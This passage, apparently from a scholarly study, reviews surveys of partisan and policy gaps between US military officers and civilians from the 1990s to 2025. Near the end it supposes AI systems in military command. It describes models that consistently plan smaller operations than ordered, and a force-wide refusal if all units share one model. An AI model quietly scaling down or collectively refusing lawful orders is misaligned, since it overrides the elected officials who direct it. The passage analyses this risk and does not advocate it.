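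He also reports that 11 percent of the Army and 33 percent of civilians were Democrats. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 32 percent Republican in both groups. By these estimates, the Army had fewer Democrats than the country and correspondingly more people who claimed neither party. Enlisted soldiers therefore resembled the public much more in ideology than in party. In a separate study, Inbody also found enlisted personnel strongly independent compared with civilians.

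Inferring people's party from their opinions is risky here, because in Holsti's surveys officers' party identification had moved much further than their other views. Annenberg polled service members in October 2004 and found 47 percent Republicans, 26 percent independents and 15 percent Democrats. Both sets of figures show few Democrats, but they differ by about 15 points on the share of Republicans.

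Dempsey writes that officers also seemed to form their opinions on the proper uses of the military independently of their party, so a president could not have predicted an officer's advice on an intervention from the officer's party. Party mattered more to their views on spending. Republican officers mostly wanted to spend more on defense, while Democratic officers were divided, and there were smaller party differences over homeland security and foreign aid.

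### Polls of military newspaper readers

Dempsey wrote his New Republic article in response to an October 2008 poll by the Military Times, a publisher of newspapers for service members. Military respondents preferred John McCain to Barack Obama by nearly three to one. Peter Feaver told the paper that eight years of frustration with the Bush administration had apparently not undermined the military's Republican leanings as much as many had expected.

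Dempsey objected that the poll's respondents were whiter, older and more senior than the force as a whole. If, for example, 60 percent of officers and 30 percent of enlisted personnel were Republicans, and officers made up 14 percent of the force, then 34 percent of the force would be Republican. A poll in which officers made up half of the respondents would show 45 percent.

The pollster can correct for rank by weighting, but readers also differ from other people of the same rank. A sergeant who reads a military newspaper and answers its poll is probably more committed to a military career than other sergeants, and the career soldiers in Dempsey's survey were more conservative than enlisted soldiers as a whole. If 40 percent of the enlisted readers are Republicans, compared with 30 percent of all enlisted personnel, the poll still shows 43 percent after weighting for rank. Collecting more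 replies doesn't correct this bias, because they come from the same kind of people. The margin of error doesn't account for it either, because it assumes that every member of the force had a known chance of selection.

Reader polls are more believable for senior officers, the people they reach best. Columbia Magazine cites a 2004 Military Times poll in which 61 percent of senior officers were Republicans, 20 percent independents and 13 percent Democrats. The Republican share is close to the Triangle survey's 64 percent, even though the two surveys found their officers in different ways.

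### Junior officers and Urben's survey

Dempsey thought the Republican advantage in the officer corps might be temporary. It was greatest among senior officers, while those who had joined after 2001 were almost as likely to be Democrats as Republicans. He attributed this difference to when the officers joined. Senior officers in 2004 had entered the Army in the late 1970s and 1980s, when Republicans had a strong advantage on defense. This explanation fits them better than the colonels Holsti surveyed in 1996, most of whom had joined before Reagan took office.

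The same pattern could appear without any change between generations if young Democrats left the Army early or became Republicans as they rose in rank. In Columbia Magazine, Dempsey described one way this might happen. An undecided cadet sees that everyone at West Point appears to be a Republican and assumes he should be one too. Another young person sees the same thing and never applies.

Heidi Urben surveyed a random sample of Army officers in 2009 and told The World, a public radio program, that about 60 percent identified as Republicans. Evidently, most still identified with the party despite two long wars and the end of the Bush presidency. Dempsey had reported a 16 percent fall in Republican identification among senior Army officers between 2004 and 2006, with hardly any gain for the Democrats. Either many of those officers had returned to the party by 2009 or the samples differed,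 and it is hard to say which without repeated surveys of the same kind of officers.

Urben's more original finding was that most of these attachments were weak. She let officers say whether they leaned toward a party or identified with it weakly or strongly, and most were weak partisans or independents. Feaver and Kohn could not check this in 1999 because they asked only a single question about party, which puts a campaign volunteer in the same category as somebody who vaguely prefers one side. James Corless, an Air Force major who reviewed Urben's book *Party, Politics, and the Post-9/11 Army* (2021), finds the result encouraging because it makes officers look less like a voting bloc. He also notes that independents were not the largest group, though they would be in an ideally apolitical military.

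About 70 percent of the officers reported no change in party affiliation. Urben concluded that officers form their attitudes early in life and keep them, which counts against the idea that service makes officers Republican but doesn't rule it out, because the other 30 percent could produce a large shift. If 20 of every 100 officers had moved to the Republicans and 10 had moved away, a group that started 50 percent Republican would have ended 60 percent Republican. If all 30 had moved to the Republicans, a group that ended at 60 percent would have started at 30 percent, which is close to what Holsti found among senior officers in 1976.

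Officers were also relying on memory, and people tend to remember their earlier opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. Those who had changed their minds about the military and resigned were not in the sample. Still, if the Army were converting large numbers of Democrats, more than three in ten officers would probably remember changing.

### Criticizing civilian leaders in public

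In *Party, Politics and Deciding What Is Proper*, Urben reports that a majority of officers still believed the active-duty military should not criticize civilian leaders publicly, but fewer than in the late 1990s. She found the decline surprising because relations between officers and civilians had been so poor by the end of Clinton's presidency, and suggested that the Army's frustrations in Iraq and Afghanistan might explain it.

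The decline matters for civilian control regardless of officers' views on any particular policy, because a president who can count less on officers' restraint has to rely more on punishment. But part of the decline may come from differences between the samples. Urben's officers came from the Army alone and included people who would never attend a war college, while the Triangle officers came from several services and were mostly headed for higher rank. If the most ambitious officers are also the most careful about the rule, a broader sample would show less support for it even if officers' views had not changed.

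On another question, officers became more supportive of civilian control. According to Corless's review, the share of mid-level and senior officers who agreed that military officials, rather than civilian leaders, should run a war fell by 30 percent over the two decades of surveys Urben compared. Urben thinks the long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan may explain this too. Both changes make sense together if officers had lost confidence that the military would run a war better, while becoming angrier at the civilians running these two wars.

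### What veterans thought of the wars

*The Military-Civilian Gap* (Pew Research Center, 2011) reports on surveys of 1,853 veterans and 2,003 American adults in the summer of 2011. Of the veterans, 712 had served after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Post-9/11 veterans were hard to find because they made up little more than 1 percent of the population. Paul Taylor, who led the project, said at the report's launch that polling firms had contacted about 54,000 households over six months to ask whether a veteran lived there. Most of the veterans answered by telephone, but 214 of the post-9/11 veterans answered online.

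The study's 2,003 adults were a sample of the whole public, including some veterans, though many people describe the study as a comparison of veterans with civilians. This overlap makes the measured gaps slightly smaller. If veterans make up a tenth of all adults, removing them would lower the public's Republican share by about one point.

| 2011 | Republican | Independent | Democrat | Conservative |
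|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-9/11 veterans | 36% | 35% | 21% | 40% |
| Earlier veterans | 30% | 36% | 26% | 49% |
| All adults | 23% | 35% | 34% | 37% |

The margin of error was 5.7 points for the post-9/11 veterans and 2.5 for the public, so chance is an unlikely explanation only for differences of more than about six points. The 13-point gaps in party are well above that threshold, but the three-point gap in ideology could be due to chance. Recent veterans were more Republican than older ones but less conservative, which is further evidence that party and ideology measure different things.

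Pew also found that post-9/11 veterans were only a little more likely than the public to think the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq had been worth fighting. Half of the veterans thought so about Afghanistan, compared with 41 percent of the public, and 44 percent thought so about Iraq, compared with 36 percent. A third of the veterans thought neither war had been worth it. The two groups gave practically the same answers when asked whether overwhelming force is the best way to defeat terrorism or creates hatred that leads to more of it, with about half of each choosing the second view.

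Recent veterans and the public differed more about what the military should do and how. Among recent veterans, 59 percent considered nation building, such as rebuilding political and economic institutions in Iraq and Afghanistan, an appropriate role for the military, compared with 45 percent of the public. Recent veterans were also more likely to approve of drone strikes (87 percent, compared with 68 percent of the public).

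Officers in the Triangle survey had been less eager than influential civilians for humanitarian operations, so the answers on nation building look like a reversal. The two surveys are not directly comparable, though, because many of Pew's veterans had carried out the mission they were judging, while the Triangle officers were considering possible ones. Military service in general does not explain the recent veterans' higher approval, since only 45 percent of earlier veterans approved, the same as the public. Their experience of these particular wars might explain it, or simply their younger age.

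Veterans exposed to casualties supported both wars more than other recent veterans did. This fits poorly with the idea that seeing combat makes people reluctant to use force, though people who lost friends in a war have a strong reason to want it to have been worthwhile.

Post-9/11 veterans were more critical than the public of Obama's performance as commander in chief, but Pew found little difference within each party. Among Democrats, 83 percent of the recent veterans and 80 percent of the public approved. Among Republicans, 75 percent of the recent veterans and 70 percent of the public disapproved. The overall gap arose because a larger share of the veterans were Republicans.

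### Why veterans are not officers

The Pew results don't show that the partisan gap has narrowed since 1999. The 1999 survey found eight Republicans for every Democrat and Pew found fewer than two, but the first covered officers and the second covered veterans, most of whom were never officers. If recent veterans had the same mix of ranks as the Army, only about 100 of the 712 in Pew's survey had been officers. With so few officers in the sample, the officer corps could be very conservative without raising the average much. If 63 percent of the former officers called themselves conservative, as in Dempsey's survey, and 36 percent of the other veterans did, the overall figure would be 40 percent, which is what Pew found.

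Pew also excluded anyone still on active duty, such as an officer who was a captain in 2006 and had since become a lieutenant colonel. If people with certain views leave sooner, recent veterans over-represent those views. KFF's *After the Wars*, a poll it ran with The Washington Post, surveyed active-duty soldiers as well as veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan, so it included people who had stayed. But that poll was not designed to represent officers either.

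Veterans also no longer carry out orders. Their opinions are good evidence of how people regard a war they fought in, and veterans in Congress or the White House may influence policy. But a president who wants to know whether his commanders will be slow to carry out his orders needs to know what those commanders think.

### A public without an opinion

Kori Schake, a researcher at Stanford's Hoover Institution, and James Mattis, a retired Marine general who later became defense secretary, commissioned two surveys of the American public for their book *Warriors and Citizens* (2016). The polling firm YouGov conducted them in 2013 and 2014. The Hoover Institution promoted them as the most comprehensive survey of public attitudes about military issues since 1998.

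Like the Triangle study, these surveys separated influential people from everyone else. In the second survey, YouGov questioned about 995 members of the public and 512 people it classed as elites, but no separate military sample. The surveys could measure differences among civilians, and what civilians believed about the military, but not how civilian and military views differed.

The results on personal contact are a surprise to anyone who expects elites to be the more isolated group:

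| YouGov, second survey | Public | Elites |
|---|---|---|
| Served after 1991, or has close family who did | 20% | 17% |
| Works with a veteran | 28% | 51% |
| Socialized with someone in the military or their spouse in the past 30 days | 35% | 47% |

The difference in service is within the margin of error, but the elites had much more contact with the military at work. Part of this must be because some members of the public were retired or had no job, and so had no colleagues. The difference in socializing is harder to explain that way. Socializing with soldiers does not make anyone a good judge of military advice, but these figures give little support to the claim that the civilian elite had lost touch with the military.

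Schake and Mattis were more struck by how many people declined to answer. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Disconnect Beneath the Praise for U.S. Military* (2016) reports that 88 percent of Americans said they were proud of those who serve, yet more than half of YouGov's respondents said they had no opinion or did not know when asked some basic questions about the military. *From Citizen Soldier to Secular Saint* (2021) attributes this to unfamiliarity. In Carnegie Council's *Dangerous Delegation* (2018), Schake went further and said the public was not engaged enough in questions of war and peace.

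Large numbers of "don't know" answers make a preference gap hard even to define. Suppose that 30 percent of civilians favor a policy, 15 percent oppose it and 55 percent have no opinion, while 60 percent of officers favor it. Officers are 30 points more favorable than civilians as a whole, but seven points less favorable than civilians who have an opinion, 67 percent of whom are in favor. Both figures are correct, and a headline could use either.

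YouGov also asked about the duty to obey. One set of questions asked what military leaders should do if they disagreed with a presidential decision to withdraw from Afghanistan in 2014, such as supporting it anyway, testifying to Congress or taking their concerns to the public. Another distinguished unwise orders from illegal ones and offered responses that ranged from carrying out the order to leaking it to the press. These questions bear more directly on the theory of shirking than those about religion or party, but only civilians answered them. An excerpt from the book, published on Strategic Study India (2016), describes public disaffection with elected leaders over war strategy as one of the most important gaps in the data. This gap between voters and politicians could make a general more willing to resist if he expects the public to take his side.

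### The picture of 1999, revised

The Triangle survey's best-known result held up. About 60 percent of Army officers were still Republicans a decade later, and Dempsey's random sample confirmed that around two thirds of senior officers called themselves conservative. But it was wrong to describe this, as people often had, as the politics of "the military". Senior officers made up only 6 percent of the Army, and enlisted soldiers, who made up most of it, were about as conservative as civilians and less attached to either party.

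The correction matters less for civilian control than one might expect from the numbers, because the 6 percent are the ones who advise presidents and write the plans. It matters more for how orders are carried out, because sergeants and privates apply the rules of engagement on patrol, and a study of war college students cannot show how they feel about those rules.

These surveys added little evidence on attitudes to the use of force. Pew's veterans did not share the Triangle officers' lack of enthusiasm for missions short of conventional war, but they were mostly former enlisted personnel. Neither Urben's survey of officers nor YouGov's survey of civilians included the other group. By 2014, the best direct comparison of officers' and civilians' views on using force was still the one from 1998–99, before either war had begun.

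## Surveys in a polarized country, 2015 to 2026

After 2015, researchers returned to the senior military schools that had supplied many of the Triangle survey's officers, and asked the public some of the survey's questions for the first time in two decades. The two parties had moved further apart by then. President Donald Trump, who took office in 2017 praising "my generals", soon fell out with many of them, and civilians in each party gained new reasons to like or dislike the military's leaders. It became much harder to compare officers' opinions with those of "civilians" as a single group.

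### Senior officers in the Trump years

Bryant and Swaney (2017), in *Deconstructing the “Warrior Caste”*, report on 278 officers whom they surveyed between October 2016 and February 2017. The officers ranged from lieutenant colonel to brigadier general (or the naval equivalents). They were either studying at the National Defense University or had recently finished Capstone, the course for new generals and admirals. The Triangle researchers had used both places, so the party figures are roughly comparable:

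| | Republican | Democrat | Independent or no party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers, 1998–99 (Triangle) | 64% | 8% | 27% |
| Officers, 2016–17 (Bryant and Swaney) | 55% | 10% | 32% |
| Public (Gallup, published January 2016) | 26% | 29% | 40% |

With about 600 officers in the first sample and 278 in the second, the margin of error on the change is around seven points. The nine-point fall in the share of Republicans is therefore probably real, but the five-point rise in independents could be chance. Bryant and Swaney call the number of independents a large jump from earlier surveys, a description that fits better when the comparison is with Holsti's 22 percent in 1996 than with the Triangle survey's 27. They also warn that some officers may have been distancing themselves from an ugly election rather than from a party. Even after the fall, Republicans outnumbered Democrats among these officers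 by more than five to one, while Democrats slightly outnumbered Republicans in the country as a whole.

The sample was 94 percent male, 89 percent white and 95 percent Christian. About 17 of the officers were women, too few to show how the views of the senior ranks would change if they included more women. Bryant and Swaney also worry about how little contact these officers had with civilians. Forty-one percent of them came from military families. Of the Army officers selected for brigadier general between 2008 and 2016, only 22 percent had a graduate degree from a civilian institution. An officer who earns a master's degree at a war college spends that year mostly with other officers, and misses one of the few chances in a career to argue with civilians of similar age and education.

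Heidi Urben found the same drift in party affiliation at about the same time in *Like, Comment, Retweet* (2017), a survey of more than 500 West Point cadets and National Defense University officers. Most still called themselves conservative and Republican, but apparently fewer did than at any time in the previous 30 years.

She mainly studied how they behaved on social media. On some questions, half of the respondents said that friends on active duty had made insulting, rude or disdainful comments about politicians, elected officials or the president. Military law makes it an offense for an officer to use contemptuous words about the president, so the figure caused some alarm. But the figure counts people who saw such comments, and hundreds of friends can see the comments of a single officer. If each respondent follows 100 people on active duty, and only seven in every thousand of those post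 such remarks, about half of the respondents will have seen one (1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5). The survey is good evidence that officers were seeing partisan contempt from their colleagues, but it is a poor measure of how many colleagues felt it.

Democrats and liberals were more likely to report these comments and to say that their friends' politics made them uncomfortable. Their military friends were also more politically varied, so they may simply have had more chances to take offense.

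Campaign donations provide a check on officers' survey answers, because donating costs money. *Polarized Patriots* (2025) uses public records of officers' political donations and argues that they are likely to reveal partisan and ideological divides among the officers who give. But these officers are an unusual group. Most of the Army officers Urben surveyed in 2009 were weak partisans or independents, and such people seldom donate to candidates. Donors could therefore be widely divided even if many other officers are indifferent.

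### Do officers think they are better than civilians?

Bryant, Swaney and Urben then worked together on a larger survey, published as *From Citizen Soldier to Secular Saint*. It covers 597 West Point cadets and 621 officers from major to colonel, most of them students at the National Defense University or the Army War College. Respondents answered online between December 2017 and March 2020, and nearly three quarters were from the Army. The researchers did not claim that the sample represented the officer corps. Like the Triangle researchers, they wanted people likely to rise in rank.

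They suspected that two decades of public praise had persuaded officers that they were exceptional. To test this, they asked whether military culture is "generally superior to the rest of society today". A quarter agreed, 43 percent disagreed, and about a third were neutral.

In the Triangle survey, 77 percent of military leaders agreed that civilian society would be better off if it adopted more of the military's values and customs. Someone could agree with that because they wished civilians were more punctual, or looked after each other better, without thinking the military superior in general. The newer question is a much stronger test of contempt, and it also offered a neutral answer to anyone who found it embarrassing. The difference between the two results therefore doesn't show that military arrogance collapsed.

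A second question asked whether people who haven't served should generally refrain from questioning or criticizing the military:

| Share agreeing | Military culture is superior | Those who haven't served shouldn't criticize |
|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 22% | 30% |
| Officers | 27% | 11% |
| Republicans | 31% | 22% |
| Democrats | 15% | 18% |
| White respondents | 27% | 19% |
| Black respondents | 14% | 28% |

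Officers were slightly more likely than cadets to think their culture superior, but barely a third as likely to think it beyond criticism. Bryant, Swaney and Urben find this encouraging and suggest that long exposure to professional norms teaches officers to accept outside scrutiny. That may be true, but people who resent scrutiny may also leave before they become colonels.

Timing could also have contributed. In October 2017 the White House press secretary, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, told a reporter that it would be "highly inappropriate" to debate a four-star general. Her remark was one reason the researchers asked the question, and the cadets answered it only two or three months later.

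Republicans were twice as likely as Democrats to consider military culture superior, and white respondents were twice as likely as Black ones. Bryant, Swaney and Urben call this a new gap within the military elite. Only 38 percent of the Black cadets would encourage a young person close to them to join, compared with 77 percent of the Black officers. The number of Black cadets was small, but if the difference is real, it will affect who joins. Such differences are easy to miss in an average for "officers", which mostly describes the views of white Republican men.

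Scholars had worried about officers' contempt for civilians ever since Ricks wrote about the Marines, without showing that it made any difference to obedience. Brooks and Grewal tried to fill this hole. They argue that an officer who thinks military culture superior will have less confidence in civilian leaders, doubting their ability, their motives and whether they deserve respect. Such an officer will then be more willing to support three kinds of resistance:

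- constraining civilians, by appealing to the public or to other elites so that a president has fewer options;
- contesting their decisions, by insisting while giving advice that they follow the military's preference;
- limiting their authority, by claiming whole areas of policy for the military to oversee.

They tested the argument on the 2,901 officers and cadets of the Triangle survey, 275 veterans whom YouGov surveyed in 2014 for Schake and Mattis, and 770 West Point cadets they surveyed themselves in 2020. In all three groups, feelings of superiority were strongly correlated with a low opinion of civilian leaders and with support for actions that weaken civilian control.

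The correlation doesn't show which attitude came first. Pride in military life may lead officers to despise politicians, or officers who already despise politicians may conclude that military life is better. Partisanship is a more worrying complication. The Triangle officers answered under Bill Clinton and the veterans under Barack Obama, so a mostly Republican group had partisan reasons to distrust the president. But the correlation also held among the cadets, who answered under Trump, so dislike of Democratic presidents can't be the whole explanation.

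In the theory of shirking, an officer with these attitudes loses less self-respect by disobeying, even if he disagrees with the president no more than before.

### Officers and the public on foreign policy

For *Is There a Public–Military Gap in the United States?*, Zachary Zwald and Jeffrey Berejikian asked the public and 470 active-duty officers the same questions about foreign policy, which none of the studies above did. The questions covered the proper role of military force, how involved the United States should be in the world, where its security was heading over the next decade, and the causes and costs of future wars.

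Zwald and Berejikian asked whether Huntington's contrast between a liberal society and a conservative "military mind" held for beliefs about foreign policy. They found that it did in some respects, but that other important differences did not fit it. So "more conservative" is a poor summary of how officers differ from the public on foreign policy, much as Dempsey had found it a poor summary of their views on domestic spending.

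Only some of these questions concern preferences. An officer who expects a major war within ten years will want a larger army than a civilian who does not, even if the two would agree completely given the same forecast. The president could close that gap with a good intelligence briefing, but a briefing would not settle a disagreement about when the country may use force. That second kind of disagreement is the kind that gives officers a reason to resist an order.

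### Who should have the final say

Public opinion matters to civilian control because popular generals are harder to punish, especially if voters think the general should have been making the decision. Ronald Krebs, Robert Ralston and Aaron Rapport surveyed 1,921 Americans about this in 2019 for *No Right to Be Wrong*. They described disagreements between a president and his advisers over a military mission, and asked whether the president should follow the advice anyway.

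| Share saying the president should follow advice he disagrees with, 2019 | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior officers object to a mission | 39% | 51% | 59% |
| Senior officers approve of a mission | 31% | 37% | 49% |
| Senior officers advise on using forces in battle | 35% | 47% | 52% |
| Civilian advisers object to a mission | 26% | 34% | 49% |
| Civilian advisers approve of a mission | 23% | 27% | 38% |

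Many people in both parties would have let officers overrule an elected president, even on whether to fight at all. Democrats were more willing to do so than Republicans, which is surprising because one would expect conservatives to be more deferential to the military. Krebs and his colleagues argue that Democrats distrusted Trump more than they distrusted the generals, and hoped the generals would restrain him.

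The last two rows of the table support this explanation, but they also limit what we can conclude from the survey about the military. Democrats wanted civilian advisers, as well as officers, to overrule Trump. When advisers objected to a mission, the gap between the parties was about 24 points if the advisers were civilians and 19 points if they were officers. So the party difference reflects opinions of Trump at least as much as opinions of the armed forces. Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to want close civilian scrutiny of how the military uses its forces on the battlefield (49 percent, compared with 41), which suggests that they had not come to revere generals.

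Krebs and his colleagues also repeated a question that YouGov had asked in 2013, when Obama was president. Then, 34 percent of Republicans and 9 percent of Democrats said a president at war should basically follow his generals' advice. In 2019 the figures were 11 and 28 percent. The two parties had exchanged positions, as one would expect if people favor deferring to generals more when they dislike the president.

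These respondents came from an online panel. They matched the country fairly well on sex, race and party but were poorer, with a median household income between $20,000 and $39,999, compared with a national benchmark above $55,000.

In June 2021, five months into Joe Biden's presidency, Krebs and Ralston put questions from the Triangle survey to 913 people from the same panel provider. In 1998–99, 53 percent of the public had agreed that high-ranking civilian officials, rather than high-ranking officers, should have the final say on whether to use force. In 2021, 43 percent did. The share who strongly agreed fell from about 30 percent in each party to 24 percent among Democrats and 15 percent among Republicans.

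With samples of this size, the margin of error on the change is between four and five points, so chance is a poor explanation for a ten-point fall. Krebs and Ralston interpret it as growing deference to the military. But the Triangle researchers had interviewed the public by telephone, and nearly everyone took a side, with 53 percent choosing civilians and about 44 percent choosing officers. People find it easier to take no side when they answer on a screen. On another question in 2021, about 15 percent neither agreed nor disagreed. If as many did so on the question of who should have the final say, civilians had the support of about 51 percent of the people with an opinion (43 ÷ 85), compared with about 54 percent in 1999. The evidence that fewer Americans firmly support civilian control is therefore stronger than the evidence that more of them want officers to decide.

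By either result, the public was far less committed to civilian control than officers said they were. In the Triangle survey, only about 8 percent of officers wanted officers to have the final say on using force. Feaver and Kohn had worried about a gap in the opposite direction, on narrower matters such as exit strategies and rules of engagement.

Krebs and Ralston can only speculate about why support for civilian authority fell after the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan went badly. They suspect that voters blamed politicians for the wars, and that politicians had spent those years praising everyone in uniform. In the 2019 survey, 47 percent of those who trusted military officers said the main reason was that officers put the country first, while only 10 percent said it was that officers stay out of politics. An officer corps that took a political side might therefore lose less public trust than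 its leaders fear, at least among people who liked that side.

### Why the parties changed places

Krebs and Ralston found their most puzzling results in questions about officers speaking in public:

| Share agreeing | Republicans, 1998–99 | Republicans, 2021 | Democrats, 1998–99 | Democrats, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The military may publicly advocate policies it thinks best | 89% | 69% | 78% | 71% |
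| Members of the military should not publicly criticize senior civilians | 60% | 72% | 68% | 64% |

In the late 1990s, Republicans were more supportive than Democrats of officers speaking out, but by 2021 they no longer were. They were two points less supportive of advocacy than Democrats in 2021, a difference that could easily be chance if each party supplied 300 to 350 respondents to each survey, so it is safer to say only that their earlier enthusiasm had gone. On public criticism, the parties seem to have switched positions, with Republicans becoming the less supportive party. Most of the change was among Republicans, and the small changes among Democrats could be noise.

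A desire for officers to speak out against the other party's president does not explain the difference between these two surveys, because Democrats held the White House during both. It does explain the change between 2013 and 2019 well, when the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican. But Republicans in 2021 had the same reason to want outspoken generals under Biden as under Clinton. Krebs and Ralston had predicted in their earlier article that Republicans would want them, and they acknowledge that the prediction was wrong.

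They suggest instead that Republicans had changed their minds about whose side the generals were on, which they call the "Tucker Carlson effect", after the television host. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, walked with Trump across Lafayette Square in June 2020 after police had cleared it of protesters, and later said he should not have been there. In June 2021, the month of the survey, he defended teaching officers about systemic racism, and Republican politicians called the military's leaders "woke". Whether people want to hear from generals would then depend on whether they think the generals share their politics, not on who is president.

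In The International Security Podcast's *Why Populists Love Dead Soldiers and Hate Live Officers*, Krebs extends the argument beyond the United States. Right-wing populist leaders, he says, celebrate soldiers, especially fallen ones, but their enthusiasm for the military rarely lasts. If he is right, a survey question about "the military" groups sergeants with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, though a Republican in 2021 may have felt quite differently about them.

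Perceptions of the generals' politics could explain the results, but Krebs and Ralston did not test this directly. The president was a Democrat in both 1998–99 and 2021, but Republicans controlled Congress in the first period and Democrats in the second, so "senior civilians" meant different people. The parties' members had also changed. Some of the 2021 Republicans had been Democrats or children in 1999, and only a survey that followed the same people could show how many had changed their minds.

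Who held the presidency still mattered, however. Urben (2025), in *Politicization of the Military*, an essay in Daedalus, warns that efforts to pull the armed forces into partisan politics will make the public lose trust in them. The essay cites Gallup's 2025 poll, according to Small Wars Journal's *Politicization of the Military* (2026), a summary that quotes it at length. Seven months into Trump's second term, Republicans' confidence in the military had risen by 18 percentage points and Democrats' had fallen by 21. The difference between the parties therefore moved by 39 points, too quickly for changes in the officer corps to explain, since nearly all the officers were the same people.

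Confidence in the military doesn't measure the preference gap, though people have often used it that way. Someone can trust officers while disagreeing with them, or lose confidence in them because a president from the opposing party has taken office. *Specific Sources of Trust in Generals*, by Margulies and Blankshain, uses two long-running national surveys to examine what makes individual Americans trust the military. Its results count against the argument that high trust goes with a widening gap between the military and society.

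### Which civilians are the yardstick?

Polarization makes the size of the gap harder to define. The Triangle researchers compared officers with the civilian elite and with the public, two civilian groups that were each about evenly divided between the parties. An average summarized either group reasonably well as long as Republicans and Democrats did not differ too much. When they differ a great deal, hardly anyone holds the average opinion, and no president is likely to govern by it.

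The table below shows an invented policy in two periods. In both, Republican, Democratic and independent officers think exactly as their civilian counterparts do. The officers have the party mix that Bryant and Swaney found, with everyone outside the two parties counted as independent.

| Share favoring the policy | Parties close together | Parties far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 55% | 80% |
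| Democrats | 45% | 20% |
| Independents | 50% | 50% |
| Public, evenly divided by party | 50% | 50% |
| Officers (55% Republican, 10% Democrat, 35% independent) | 52% | 64% |

The gap between officers and the public grows from two points to 14 because civilians move apart in their views and officers, who are mostly on one side, move with that side. Military service hasn't changed anyone's views, and the officer corps has recruited nobody new. A researcher who compared only the two averages might wrongly attribute the wider gap to what officers are taught in the war colleges.

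The gap with either party is larger still. In the polarized period, officers are 44 points more favorable than Democrats and 16 points less favorable than Republicans. The principal in Feaver's theory is the elected government, not the average citizen, so elections determine which gap matters more. If a Republican president replaces a Democratic one and each shares their party's view, officers go from wanting much more of the policy than the president does to wanting somewhat less. The officers' own views may not have changed, and most of them will still be serving under the next president.

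The logic of shirking implies that officers' temptation to resist rises and falls with election results. A small gap with the current president offers limited reassurance, because officers who agree closely with one administration may disagree sharply with the next. A president who narrows the gap by promoting officers of his own party makes the problem worse for his successor. Urben warns that promotions based on partisan tests would divide the military and make it less effective.

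Officers can also have more than one principal at a time. In 2023 Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama blocked the promotions of generals and admirals for about eleven months to protest a Defense Department policy on travel for abortions. The holds affected more than 400 senior officers, according to Urben, as quoted in Small Wars Journal. The officers had not shirked, but one group of civilians penalized them for serving under a policy that another group had set. In the theory, punishment deters because it follows disobedience. It deters less well once officers can expect to be punished for obeying, and an officer who resists the president can hope that half of Congress will protect him.

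Urben mainly blames civilian politicians for politicizing the military, because they make campaign appearances with troops and seek endorsements from retired generals. She also rejects the idea that officers should save the country from bad but lawful orders, because that would undermine civilian control. By contrast, an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) calls fears of a partisan military largely unfounded. It blames the worst conduct on a small but influential group of politicians, military leaders and veterans, and considers the legal and professional limits on the military strong.

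These judgments rest on different evidence, so they conflict less than they seem to. Urben points to what politicians do, what the public believes and what officers post online. The more optimistic view is mostly about whether serving leaders stay out of politics. Krebs and Ralston also thought in 2021 that senior active-duty officers were still doing so, but they expected this norm to decay eventually if the public kept treating the military as one more political actor.

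A survey can handle civilians divided by party if it reports the military's gap with each party separately and repeats the questions under presidents of both parties. Otherwise it is hard to tell whether officers have changed their views of civilian authority or their opinion of the president. Bryant, Swaney and Urben included the Triangle survey's questions on whether officers should advise or insist. But the Triangle officers answered under Clinton and the later group answered under Trump, so even with identical wording, a comparison would not separate two decades of change from the change of party in the White House.

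## Where a preference gap in AI-run forces would come from

Explanations of the human gap mostly point to who joins, who stays, what service does to people and what the organization rewards. No country has yet handed most staff and operational decisions to AI, so nobody can survey an AI-run force. The nearest evidence comes from language models, AI systems trained on text that answer questions and can act through software tools. American intelligence and defense agencies have used one such model, Anthropic's Claude, since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

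A model's preference here means a consistent tendency to pick some outcomes over others, whether or not the model wants anything. If an AI system consistently plans smaller operations than the president asked for, he has much the same problem as with a reluctant general.

### Choosing a developer instead of recruits

When a government buys a model, it chooses a developer that has already chosen the model's training text. Applied to AI, the selection hypothesis is that models from some companies or countries lean a certain way before any soldier uses them.

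Researchers disagree about how much a model's politics depend on its developer. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) tested models on the Political Compass, an online questionnaire, and found that all of them were economically left and socially libertarian. It suggests that the developers all draw on similar text. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) lists similar results. Sakhawat and colleagues placed 96.3 percent of models in the same quadrant, and Dormuth and colleagues found more than 75 percent agreement between models and left-wing parties on a German voting guide. On this evidence, a government that switched developers would get models with much the same politics.

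Other studies find clear political differences between models. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) compared two Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek, with the American models Gemini and GPT. Gemini leaned right and GPT leaned furthest left. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues. DeepSeek consistently supported the Chinese government, while the others mostly took the opposite side.

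These findings are largely compatible because the studies ask different questions. Models give similar answers about taxes and personal freedom but differ by country on the conduct of particular states. The second kind of question matters more for an armed force. A model's answers on abortion need not affect how it plans a blockade, but its answers on Taiwan might. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* also argues that measured bias depends on the instrument, which is a reason to distrust any single score. Studies also disagree about the effect of model size, as *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models leaned further left, while Peng and colleagues found that size did not predict a model's position.

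The same model can also give different answers depending on the language of the question. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* found models most libertarian-left in English, and more centrist or right-leaning in languages such as Turkish and Romanian. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* tried five ways of prompting and found that changing the language moved the answers most. An alliance that gave the same model orders in English and Turkish might therefore find that its political leanings differed somewhat between the two. The surveys of officers don't help predict this effect, since nobody expects a bilingual officer's politics to depend on the language being spoken.

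The comparison with recruitment fails in a more important way, because an officer corps contains many different people. Suppose one officer in ten would refuse a particular order. The president loses a tenth of his officers and gives the job to the others. If instead one model in ten would refuse, and the whole force runs on a single model, he has a 90 percent chance of no trouble and a 10 percent chance that every unit refuses together. The average rate of refusal is the same, but only the second force can fail completely. Copies of a model do vary somewhat with their instructions and with chance, so the real contrast would be less stark. A government could reduce this risk by buying from several developers, but much less if their models share the same leanings.

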